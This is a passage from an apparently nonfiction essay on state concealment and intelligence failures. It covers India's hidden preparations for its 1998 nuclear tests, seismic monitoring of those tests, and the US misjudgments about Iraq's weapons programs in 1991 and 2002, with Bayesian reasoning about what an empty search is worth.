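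Combining sensors makes decoys easier to detect, because a flaw that shows up on any one sensor can expose the decoy. In a hypothetical example, a decoy has a 90 percent chance of passing as real in a photograph, a 50 percent chance on a thermal camera and a 40 percent chance on radar. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent. Software can also compare today's picture with last week's, and a launcher that never moves will begin to look suspicious.

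Decoys are clearly still useful, but published examples are a poor guide to how often they work. Ukrainian outlets show the dummies that Ukrainian operators recognized. A dummy that fooled an operator may appear in the statistics as a destroyed launcher.

Some recent Russian decoys seem to work even if they would not pass close inspection. In December 2026, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had left in plain view near much better-hidden real ones. An operator who finds the dummy may attack it and stop searching. The trick becomes riskier once Ukrainian operators know about it, because an obvious dummy then gives them a reason to search the nearby trees.

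## India's hidden preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests

On 14 January 1972, intelligence analysts at the US State Department warned that India could prepare an underground nuclear test without the United States noticing. They wrote that American agencies were paying little attention to the subject, so a "concerted effort by India to conceal such preparations" might well succeed. Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* reproduces the warning and the record of what followed.

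India tested its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, under the Thar Desert near Pokhran, and took the United States by surprise. In August 1972, American intelligence agencies had rated the odds that India had decided to test as "roughly even", and in the 20 months before the explosion they wrote less and less about the question. A post-mortem found that they had requested satellite photographs but never asked the photo interpreters to examine them.

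Over the next two decades, Indian scientists repeatedly asked to test again and prime ministers refused. Indira Gandhi agreed in 1982 or 1983 but changed her mind within a day. Fair (2005), in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*, found no sign that the United States knew about it.

### The photograph shown in Delhi

In late 1995 American satellites photographed new activity at Pokhran. Burr (2013) published e-mails in which US arms control staff puzzled over the pictures, which they called "clear as mud". They followed trucks and people at a drill site near the test shaft, a mound of earth for filling the shaft, and the cables that would carry measurements out of it. One day a thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones. Two days later the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

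The pictures were still alarming enough for the State Department to order a démarche (a formal diplomatic protest) on 10 December. The department wanted to keep the matter quiet, but on 15 December the New York Times reported that India seemed to be preparing a test.

Accounts of the protest differ. According to Burr, who cites a memoir by Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, Ambassador Frank Wisner met the prime minister's principal secretary, A. N. Varma, and showed him a satellite photograph. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that the Indians first demanded to know why the United States expected a test, and that Wisner answered with imagery of vehicles and test equipment being moved. Fair writes that Wisner spoke to the prime minister himself, P. V. Narasimha Rao, and doesn't mention a photograph. The accounts may describe separate meetings.

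The accounts also disagree about what the protest achieved. Clark says India agreed to suspend its preparations. Burr thinks Rao had let the scientists prepare but was never going to give the final order. A State Department analyst had reached the same conclusion in January 1996, writing that such a halfway decision would be "vintage Rao".

India learned what American satellites could see when an American ambassador shared a photograph of India's test site. Indian engineers knew what had been on the ground that day, so they could compare the picture with their own records and see which trucks and cables were visible. India also operated its own imaging satellites and had specialists who understood such pictures. The Soviet Union had learned about the KH-11 satellite by paying a spy for its manual.

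Clark believes the protest gave India "an excellent understanding" of the signs American analysts used. Admiral David Jeremiah, who investigated the 1998 failure for the director of the CIA, was more cautious. He said in a news conference transcribed by the CIA (1998) that such disclosures, by the ambassador and the press, give the other side "some insights" into what to hide. "We probably did suffer a little bit", he added, but he thought the United States had probably averted tests in 1995 and 1996.

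The second of those near-tests came in May 1996, when Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became prime minister for less than two weeks. He authorized a test, then called it off because his government was about to fall. American intelligence reportedly noticed more activity at the site. But Fair writes that it missed that the Indian team had already taken the most important step by placing at least one nuclear device in a shaft.

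### What the engineers hid in 1998

Vajpayee returned to power on 19 March 1998. The most detailed public chronology, the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), draws partly on a book by the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa. By its account, Vajpayee told his chief scientists on 20 March to get ready and on 9 April to set a date. The scientists needed 30 days. Fair dates the decision to 8 April.

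The army engineers at Pokhran had learned a good deal since 1995. Most of the measures attributed to them correspond to something American analysts were watching that year.

| What American analysts watched in 1995 | What the Indian team reportedly did in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Cables near the shaft | Buried them and put the native plants back on top |
| A mound of earth for filling the shaft | Shaped piles of sand to look like the surrounding dunes |
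| Trucks | Worked largely at night and returned heavy vehicles to the same spots by dawn |
| People at the drill sites | Sent scientists in small groups, dressed in army fatigues |

All four measures were defenses against cameras. Imagery analysts look for changes between pictures, so a truck that works all night and is back in its place by morning seems not to have moved. A physicist in fatigues looked like one of the soldiers who maintained the range.

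Most of these details come from the Indian side. Clark repeats several of them. He cites the New York Times for the buried cables but gives no source for the fatigues or for his statement that the scientists traveled under false names. Jeremiah's inquiry confirmed only that the Indians "took pains to avoid" the signs they had learned were useful to the United States.

The evidence for camouflage netting over the shafts is better, because the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces a photograph of it. The netting may have been a mistake. The Archive notes that if the shaft in the picture was one of those dug in the early 1980s, it had presumably been uncovered for almost twenty years. Suddenly covering it would have given an analyst who knew the site reason to ask why.

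The weather may have helped too. Tenet, the CIA director, told lawmakers in a closed session that India had deliberately chosen a season of sandstorms, according to Diamond in *India able to evade satellites*. Blowing sand hides the ground from cameras, though not from radar, and covers tire tracks. But the sand was probably a bonus, because the chronology gives other reasons for the date. The scientists avoided the period from 26 April to 10 May, when India's president, who did not know about the tests, was traveling abroad. Testing earlier would have made the head of India's atomic energy commission miss his daughter's wedding on 27 April, and people would have noticed his absence. The first practical date was therefore 11 May.

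The team used code words to defeat radio intercepts, calling one shaft "White House" or "Whisky" and another "Taj Mahal". Clark took this from a 2018 press article about a film based on the tests, but the Archive gives the same names, so they are probably genuine. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that the satellites "saw and heard nothing". That could mean the code words worked, or that nobody intercepted or understood the messages.

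Of the measures India took to hide the tests, the evidence is strongest for the simplest, telling almost nobody. Neither the president nor the defense minister, George Fernandes, took part in the decision. American investigators also concluded that only a few senior people knew. Jeremiah described American human intelligence in general as "seriously limited".

### Assurances and a missile range

The small circle of people who knew also made India's public statements more convincing. On 14 April, Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, visited Delhi and asked for restraint. According to American officials whom Fair cites, Vajpayee described plans for a strategic review and told Richardson not to worry. Vajpayee had approved the tests less than a week earlier. The State Department later counted 20 recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials had said they had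 no immediate plans to test.

Some of those officials may have believed it. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former ambassador to India, told ABC (1998) that the people who promised a review first did not know about the decision, and Jeremiah said he had some evidence of this. Officials who did not know could mislead foreign governments without lying, but Vajpayee knew about the decision.

Within days of the tests, Indian newspapers reported that the government had staged a diversion at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. This would have been the most elaborate of India's deceptions, but it is also the least certain. According to *Feint and jab* (Krishnan and Jose, 1998), crews spent a month unloading heavy equipment there for Trishul, a small anti-aircraft missile. American analysts supposedly mistook it for the Agni, which could carry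 a nuclear warhead, and pointed their satellites at Chandipur instead of Pokhran.

Clark presents the diversion as an apparent success. When a reporter asked Jeremiah about it, he said he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report". He had seen the classified record, but he also had a reason not to advertise an Indian success. The claim that the satellites had little or no time for Pokhran is weak, because American officials told CBS News (*How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*) that satellites had photographed the site and recorded what looked like routine activity. American officials did worry more about Indian missiles than about a nuclear test, as several later told Fair, but they had worried about the missiles for years.

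### When the satellites passed over Pokhran

Hobbyists publish the orbits of American reconnaissance satellites, so anyone could check part of the story. A week after the first explosions, *India evaded sypsats?* (Thomson, 1998) used those orbits to calculate when three optical and two radar satellites had passed over Pokhran between 6 and 11 May.

The satellite passes came in clusters. Once a half-hour error in Thomson's local times is corrected, the table shows that none of the five satellites passed over between about 2:25 and 6:15 p.m. on any of the six days, or between about 5:25 and 9:05 a.m. on the last five. The crews at Pokhran therefore had at least seven and a half hours of near or full daylight on each of those five days when no known American satellite could photograph them. Thomson noted that the United States might have had other satellites that hobbyists had lost track of.

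The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives times for the final preparations, so the two records can be compared for the last night.

| Indian time | Satellite passes | At the test site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May, 7:23 to 8:30 p.m. | Two radar | Engineers finish sealing the smallest device in its shaft |
| 9:59 p.m. to 2:05 a.m. | Five optical | Engineers place the largest device and fill its shaft |
| 4:04 to 4:17 a.m. | One radar | They have just finished that shaft |
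| 4:17 to 9:56 a.m. | None | They seal the last shaft at 7:30; planned firing time is 9:00 |
| 9:56 a.m. to 1:59 p.m. | Five optical, one radar | All three shafts are sealed |
| 1:59 to 6:15 p.m. | None | The devices explode at 3:44 |

On the last night of preparations, Indian engineers handled nuclear devices while one satellite after another passed overhead. Several writers have said that India scheduled its work for the gaps between satellites, but that night the engineers relied on darkness and whatever covered the shafts. The optical satellites also carried infrared sensors, so they may have recorded something.

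The explosions fell in a gap in satellite coverage, but this is weak evidence that India planned the timing. In the 24 hours before the test, gaps of three hours or more totaled about 11 hours, so an explosion at a random moment had a 46 percent chance of falling in one. India also had little reason to hide the moment of firing, because seismometers would record it and Vajpayee was about to announce it.

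Thomson's table does support one press report. CBS News, citing the Washington Post, said that a satellite had picked up clear evidence of test preparations at about midnight in Washington, six hours before the explosions. The table shows an optical satellite rising over Pokhran at 12:26 a.m. Washington time, on its first daylight pass. If the engineers had fired at 9 a.m. Indian time as planned, the devices would have exploded almost an hour before the satellite took that picture.

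### Why there was no warning

Tenet gave Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah answered "About equal" when a reporter asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success.

India's concealment partly explains why analysts missed the preparations. Officials who looked again at the earlier pictures still thought they showed routine work. Jeremiah had ten analysts and three assistants study the evidence for about five days, and even they found only things that "might have" led someone to suspect a test.

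Years of activity at Pokhran probably hid the final preparations more than the camouflage netting did, though India may not have planned it that way. Crews had been coming and going since the early 1990s, and one State Department official told Fair that India had kept the site in a high state of readiness since at least 1995. The scientists had also wanted to test in October 1997, but Prime Minister I. K. Gujral refused. Each false start made activity at the site look more normal, so the final preparations needed to add only a little to what analysts were used to seeing.

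On the American side, the failure began with staffing. One analyst was regularly assigned to the site. Jeremiah's ten people spent a combined total of about fifty working days on the problem. The same work would have taken that analyst ten weeks, longer than the time between Vajpayee's swearing-in and the tests. The satellites produced more pictures than the agencies could examine, and Jeremiah spoke of "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor".

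Accounts differ about who saw what on the last morning. CBS News reported that no analyst responsible for India was on duty, so nobody saw the revealing picture until people came to work on Monday, after the explosions. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a lone analyst noticed suspicious activity and was waiting for someone to review his findings. No warning reached the White House, and the picture could have given it at most six hours' notice.

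Few analysts were working on the problem because hardly anyone in Washington expected a test. The BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and on 2 April Pakistan's prime minister wrote to President Clinton warning him about India's nuclear plans. Yet on 13 April the CIA circulated a paper on the new government that barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested no change of policy was imminent (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). Jeremiah said officials had assumed the BJP would treat its platform as mere campaign talk, as Western politicians often do.

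American officials had reasons to expect that India would not test. A test would trigger American sanctions, and Clinton was planning a visit. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory believed that Indian scientists did not want to test, because they knew how limited their designs were. A year later, a State Department official told Fair that colleagues still couldn't work out why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising".

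Low expectations also affect what an analyst should conclude from an ambiguous picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain pattern of trucks is three times as likely just before a test as at other times. An analyst who initially puts the chance of a test at 2 percent should raise it to about 6 percent after seeing the trucks, and will probably not raise an alarm. If the initial estimate is 30 percent, the analyst should raise it to 56 percent and alert someone.

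The experience of 1995 suggests that expectations mattered more than camouflage. The pictures were unclear then too, but several people examined them every day, worried about what they meant, and raised the alarm. Something similar happened on 27 May 1998, two weeks after India's tests, when American officials reported that Pakistan was pouring cement into a test shaft and predicted a test within hours. Pakistan tested the next day. The comparison is not quite fair, since Pakistani ministers had been threatening to test and perhaps had less reason to hide. The CIA had also predicted that Pakistan might test as early as 17 May, eleven days too soon. But the agencies were paying close attention this time, using the same kinds of satellites they had used to watch India.

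India's assurances may therefore have done more to hide the preparations than burying its cables did. They fit what American officials already believed, which helped keep the number of people looking at Pokhran small.

Pike (1998) argued in *A Major Intelligence Failure* that analysts should have rated a test as more likely and expected India to try to hide it. He also argued that, with a warning, the United States might have talked India out of testing. Jeremiah and most of the officials Fair interviewed doubted that any warning would have changed Vajpayee's mind. Rao had been unsure about testing in 1995, but Vajpayee had wanted to test since at least 1996.

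Jeremiah recommended hiring more people to read imagery, bringing in outside experts on a country when its government changed, and asking some analysts to argue against the prevailing view. Since India now knew some of the signs the United States relied on, he also wanted the agencies to look for others. Tenet accepted all the recommendations. Richelson found the diagnosis "strikingly similar" to the one made after the 1974 test, when the reviewers had also asked for a higher priority and for someone to examine the pictures. A 1976 internal report found that those earlier recommendations had had little effect.

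### What the seismometers recorded

India said it had exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. The surprise immediately became an argument against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Clinton had sent to the Senate the previous September. If the satellites had missed the tests, a Senate aide asked Gertz, "what does that say about their ability to verify" the treaty?

The test ban treaty can be monitored without catching the preparations, because its monitoring network was designed to detect the explosion itself, as it did on 11 May. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that 62 seismic stations recorded the event and that the waveform was unmistakably that of an explosion. The stations recorded one signal rather than three, so the devices must have gone off within a fraction of a second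 of one another. Seismologists could neither confirm the number of devices nor measure them separately.

Van der Vink and colleagues calculated a total yield of about 12 kilotons, equal to 12,000 tons of high explosive, from a magnitude of 5.2, with a possible range of 5 to 25 kilotons. India claimed about 55. Indian weapons scientists defended their figure in a newsletter from their research center, BARC (1998), deriving 58 kilotons from seismic waves recorded at stations inside India. The Nuclear Weapon Archive considers their evidence weak and puts the largest device at 25 kilotons at most, compared with India's claim of 43.

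Nobody outside India recorded the two explosions announced for 13 May. The nearest open station was at Nilore in Pakistan, about 750 kilometers away, and it shows how small an explosion would have had to be to escape notice. On 11 May the signal there was 600 times as strong as the background noise. Each step on the magnitude scale means a tenfold change in the size of the wave, so the weakest signal that would match the noise has a magnitude of about

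5.2 − log₁₀(600) ≈ 5.2 − 2.8 = 2.4

In *Monitoring of the Indian underground nuclear tests of May 1998* (1998), the Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR also calculated an upper limit of magnitude 2.4 for any event at the announced time. Without the station in Pakistan, the limit would have been 2.9.

An explosion of magnitude 2.5 in solid rock would have a yield of only about 10 tons. Indian press releases said the 13 May devices had exploded in a sand dune, and loose sand muffles an explosion. Even with a generous allowance for the sand, van der Vink and colleagues put the yield at no more than about 100 tons, while India had claimed a total of 800. American researchers concluded that India had exploded three devices rather than five, according to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998). However, the Indian scientists had photographs of a small crater and radiation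 measurements from 13 May, so the explosion may instead have been much weaker than they announced.

Opponents of the treaty took the lack of a seismic signal as proof that a state could cheat. The Center for Security Policy, a Washington group led by Frank Gaffney, said that countries could now be "reasonably sure of getting away with it", according to Science magazine. Most American seismologists disagreed. Although the network was designed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons or more, they thought it would easily have picked up the 800-ton explosion that India claimed, if it had occurred. The network could still miss a test of a few tons. Van der Vink and colleagues argued that this mattered less because the treaty was meant to stop states from developing advanced weapons, above all thermonuclear ones, which would require larger tests.

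Nine months before India's tests at Pokhran, the United States had made the opposite mistake, relying on signs of preparation to infer a Russian test that had not happened. In August 1997, satellites photographed activity at Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya that American officials called "a dead ringer" for nuclear test preparations. Seismometers recorded a small tremor on 16 August, and four days later the United States told Russia that it had probably carried out a nuclear explosion.

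The tremor was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, more than 130 kilometers from the test site. Seismologists estimate the distance to a tremor from the delay between its fast compression waves and its slower shear waves; each second of delay corresponds to about 8 kilometers. A single station gives the distance but not the direction, and the Finnish station the analysts relied on was almost equally far from the test site and the earthquake. Records from a second Finnish station, which the analysts had left out, put the tremor at least 80 kilometers from the site. The activity in the photographs may have been preparation for experiments with conventional explosives, which the treaty allows.

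In October 1999 the Senate voted the treaty down.

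## Iraq: a program missed in 1991 and one imagined in 2002

In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War air campaign, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, recounts how wrong this was. Iraq had been working on a bomb for most of a decade. Davis and Kay, who had helped uncover the program as inspectors, put its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992).

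In October 2002 the same agencies made the opposite mistake, partly because of their error in 1991. They told President George W. Bush that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. American troops invaded the following March and found no stockpiles and no such programs.

### Plants that did not look nuclear

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American target list contained two nuclear sites on the eve of the bombing in January 1991. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. The United States knew about some of the others but had misidentified them. The Pentagon said that aircraft never attacked the Furat plant, where Iraq intended to make centrifuges, because planners took it for a general industrial site (Los Angeles Times, *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says*, 1991).

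The biggest plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad. It had no security fence because the surrounding area was a closed military zone, and an underground line brought its electricity from a substation several kilometers away. The plant lacked two of the signs an analyst would expect at a secret enrichment site, whether or not Iraq had planned it that way.

During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Then an American plane, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site mattered. They bombed it heavily, still without knowing what it was for, and also bombed Ash Sharqat in the north, where Iraq was putting up identical buildings.

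### A method that experts had written off

Tarmiya was for enriching uranium with magnets. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a fast chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A machine called a calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them through a voltage and bends the beam with a magnet. The radius of the curve is

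r = √(2mV ÷ q) ÷ B

where m is the atom's mass, V the voltage, q its charge and B the strength of the magnetic field. Everything but the mass is the same for both isotopes, so the heavier atoms follow a curve that is wider by a factor of √(238 ÷ 235), or 0.6 percent. With a radius of one meter, the two beams land about 13 millimeters apart after half a circle, and a separate pocket can catch each one.

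The method works but is very slow. The Iraqi design called for beams of 150 milliamps. Running continuously, one such beam carries about 12 kilograms of uranium a year, including little more than 80 grams of uranium-235. The United States used calutrons for its first atomic bomb and then gave them up for a cheaper process. American analysts had ruled them out for Iraq as slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a September 1991 New York Times report. They expected Iraq to use centrifuges.

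Iraq had good reasons to choose differently. It had cheap hydroelectric power that often went unused, modern electronics made calutrons more reliable than they had been in the 1940s, and no export controls covered the parts. Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for the magnets from Europe as rough castings, to specifications that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider calutrons a major error, made by the intelligence services, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) alike.

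### The convoy at Fallujah

The UN's ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and admit inspectors. The first nuclear team arrived on 14 May 1991, and Iraq told it that Tarmiya made electrical transformers. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) explains that the inspectors noticed the site had needed an enormous supply of electricity and contained many identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense in a transformer factory. About 130 one-megawatt transformers had fed the main building. The Iraqis had spread rubble over some of the evidence at Tuwaitha, their declared research center. FAS reports that inspectors later found fresh concrete at Tarmiya where machinery had stood.

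Three kinds of evidence then came together. Reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the team left, Iraqis dug up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. A defector described a huge project for separating uranium with magnets, and the discs were parts of those magnets. Veterans of the American calutron program also studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

A second inspection team tried to catch up with the equipment. On 23 June, guards kept the inspectors out of a military camp at Abu Ghraib while heavy vehicles started up inside. When the inspectors got in three days later, the camp was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a camp at Fallujah. The guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed the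 equipment. Iraqi security men shot at them. When the UN demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one and let the inspectors spend two days examining it.

Iraq declared its enrichment programs on 7 July. The Tarmiya plant was running eight of a planned 70 separators when the war began. Davis and Kay report that it had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to 4 percent, while the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives 685 grams at 3 percent. Neither amount was usable in a bomb, but at full capacity the plant could have supplied enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

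Remote sensing missed the program for years. Once inspectors were in the country, satellites and people on the ground exposed it in about six weeks. The inspections gave Iraq a reason to move the equipment, and satellites could detect the movement.

### How one surprise prepared the next

American analysts mostly took a different lesson from 1991, that Iraq was very good at hiding things. By 1994 they agreed that it was determined to rebuild its nuclear program in secret. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that this work had begun, but they could not rule out that it had started in 1991.

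Meanwhile Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. According to the WMD Commission, it did so after a particularly invasive search in late June 1991, about the time of the convoy chase. It did this secretly and eliminated much of the evidence that could have proved the weapons were gone, so UN inspectors were left with quantities of chemicals and munitions that Iraq could not account for.

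Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq feared what he would reveal and began to disclose more. A 2006 CIA review, excerpted by Time and published by the National Security Archive (2013), concluded that these moves toward openness were "clumsy but genuine" and that most of what Iraq said by the end of 1995 was accurate. But Western analysts saw that Iraq had been hiding things until then and grew more suspicious.

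Saddam made the truth hard to believe because he wanted his enemies to think him dangerous, even as he wanted the UN to lift its sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the American government after the invasion, identified Iran as the main reason he valued weapons of mass destruction. After his capture, he told an FBI agent that fear of Iran was one reason he had misled the inspectors. The survey group's first chief, David Kay, had led the inspection team at Fallujah in 1991.

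UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. By 2002 suspicion had become close to certainty. In an article available from Brookings (2016), Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, described a prewar meeting where someone asked whether anyone doubted that Iraq was running a secret centrifuge plant. Nobody did, and three people thought it had a secret calutron plant as well.

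### Tanker trucks and missing weapons

The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held 100 to 500 tons of them. The production claim rested mainly on satellite photographs of a distinctive tanker truck, which analysts called the Samarra type. Iraq had used such trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. In 2002 analysts saw them, along with unusual guards and freshly graded soil, at ammunition depots at about eleven sites.

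The analysts inferred from the trucks that the depots held chemical weapons. They inferred from the number of trucks that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its army, and concluded from this that it must have restarted production within the past year. If each of these three inferences had an 80 percent chance of being right, provided the one before it was, the chance that all three were right would be 0.8³, or 51 percent. The estimate did not carry the doubt forward from one step to the next, so it expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons.

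The first step, treating tanker trucks as a sign of chemical weapons, was wrong. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined the barracks at Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, using inspections and interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. Tanker trucks can also carry water or help put out fires. They had been a reasonable sign of chemical weapons while Iraq was moving them, but analysts did not know how often the same trucks appeared at sites without such weapons.

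The apparent increase in activity may not have been real either. American satellites more than doubled their coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, with a large expansion in March 2002, when analysts began to notice more trucks. Many of the analysts did not know that the coverage had changed. If trucks appear in a tenth of all pictures, 100 pictures will contain about 10 sightings and 220 pictures about 22, even if nothing has changed on the ground. Comparing sightings per picture would have helped at sites with older coverage, but Al Musayyib had almost none.

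Informants added little, and the agencies considered none of their reports on renewed chemical production highly reliable. One source described a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so they decided the factory could probably make both. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq was doing little work on chemical weapons. Then an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball reported mobile biological weapons laboratories, a story he had made up. The analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding those, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

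Analysts tended to treat evidence against the programs as Iraqi deception. Iraq said the aluminum tubes it had bought were for rockets, and they matched the dimensions and material of rockets it had declared in 1996. CIA analysts dismissed this explanation as a cover story for centrifuges, although specialists at the State and Energy departments disagreed. When satellite images from 2001 contradicted the informant Curveball, analysts attributed the conflict to Iraqi deception. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN an intercepted order to remove any mention of "nerve agents" from military instructions, as proof that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study called that interpretation mistaken. An army might give the same order to hide its weapons or to remove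 the last traces of a program it had abandoned.

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the intelligence behind them (quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004). The committee blamed "group think" (quoted in the Sun Journal). The WMD Commission largely agreed. It considered the initial suspicion reasonable, given Iraq's record, but found that analysts came to demand proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

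One objection to both inquiries is that they let politicians off lightly. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but the National Security Archive points to British minutes from July 2002, in which the head of British foreign intelligence reported that in Washington "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The Bush administration certainly left out the doubts when it argued for war. But pressure from Washington does not explain why the German service, whose government opposed the war, was even more alarmed about Iraq's nuclear work. However, some foreign services shared sources with the Americans, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked.

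### What an empty search is worth

Finding nothing is evidence, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives its weight. Suppose an analyst starts out 60 percent sure that Iraq has a weapons program. A search has a 70 percent chance of finding nothing if the program exists, because Iraq hides it well, and a 98 percent chance if it does not. (The other 2 percent allows for false alarms.) After one empty search, the probability of a program is

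(0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 0.52

So one empty search should make the analyst a little less sure. After five empty searches, if they are independent, 0.7⁵ and 0.98⁵ replace 0.7 and 0.98, and the probability falls to 22 percent, which should change the analyst's mind.

If the analyst believes that Iraq's concealment is perfect, the chance of finding nothing when the program exists is 100 percent, and the estimated probability that it exists is 60.5 percent after one empty search. Each further empty search raises that estimate slightly, because a country with no program would occasionally cause a false alarm and a perfect hider never would. The same thing can happen to anyone who suspects a rival of running a secret data center.

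Few analysts would claim that a rival hides things perfectly, but even an analyst who only partly believes it will learn much less from empty searches. If the original 60 percent is split into a 30 percent chance of an ordinary hidden program and a 30 percent chance of a perfectly hidden one, five empty searches lower the total only to 49 percent, and most of what remains is the chance of a perfectly hidden program. More searches of the same kind would hardly help. The analyst needs a source that concealment from searchers would not affect, such as someone inside the program. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding.

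Their standard was too high, but it had a basis, because Iraq had hidden a large program from satellites before 1991. That concealment had worked much less well against inspectors, who found the magnets within weeks, so analysts should have given more weight to ground searches that found nothing than to satellite images that showed nothing. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they visited several hundred sites in under four months and found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. Some visits followed American tips, so the inspections were not fully independent tests, but they provided far more varied evidence than repeated images of the same buildings.

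The agencies had never set out to test their assumption that Iraq had weapons programs. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that collectors were looking for details of programs they took for granted. Gaps in the information led to requests for more information, not to doubts about whether the programs existed. The review also warned against expecting a secretive government to prove a negative to people who already assume it is lying.

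### Testing several explanations at once

The CIA analyst who recognized that Libya had staged the fire at Rabta had used analysis of competing hypotheses, a method designed to prevent this kind of error. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the method and described it in a 1999 book. An analyst using it lists every plausible explanation and every important piece of evidence, including expected evidence that is missing, then checks how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits all of them, however alarming it looks, and tries to reject explanations rather than confirm a favorite, keeping the one with the least evidence against it.

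A simplified version for Iraq might look like this:

| Evidence in early 2003 | Iraq has hidden weapons | Iraq has none but stays secretive |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker trucks at ammunition depots | Fits | Fits |
| Old chemical weapons unaccounted for | Fits | Fits |
| A record of obstructing inspectors | Fits | Fits |
| Tubes that match known rockets | Fits poorly as centrifuge parts | Fits |
| Inspectors find nothing at suspect sites | Fits poorly | Fits |

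The argument in 2002 rested mostly on the first three rows, which do little to separate the two explanations. The last two favor the correct one. But an analyst who credits Iraq with perfect concealment can still write "fits" in all five rows of the first column. The method also cannot test an explanation that nobody lists. The commission found that weapons analysts had never seriously considered whether Saddam might have given up his weapons and kept quiet about it. It doubted that considering this would have changed their conclusion, though they might have questioned their sources harder.

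The commission recommended that analysts weigh alternative explanations from the start, and American agencies now teach Heuer's method widely. Experiments have given the method little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that it reduced people's tendency to favor their first theory, but only among participants without professional experience in analysis. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that it had no significant effect on that tendency.

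David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a more direct test in 2018. They gave intelligence analysts a problem and the statistics needed to work out the correct answer. Analysts newly trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained colleagues. A companion paper in 2019 reported that the trained analysts had skipped some of the steps. The exercises were short and the problems artificial, so the results are weaker evidence about a team that works on one country for months. They still suggest that filling in a table does not replace calculating what the evidence implies.

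Mandel's group got much better results by correcting the analysts' answers afterward. They adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61 percent. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from one person to the next, so it would have helped much less in 2002, when, as the commission put it, "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

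## Underground facilities, from Soviet bunkers to Iran in 2026

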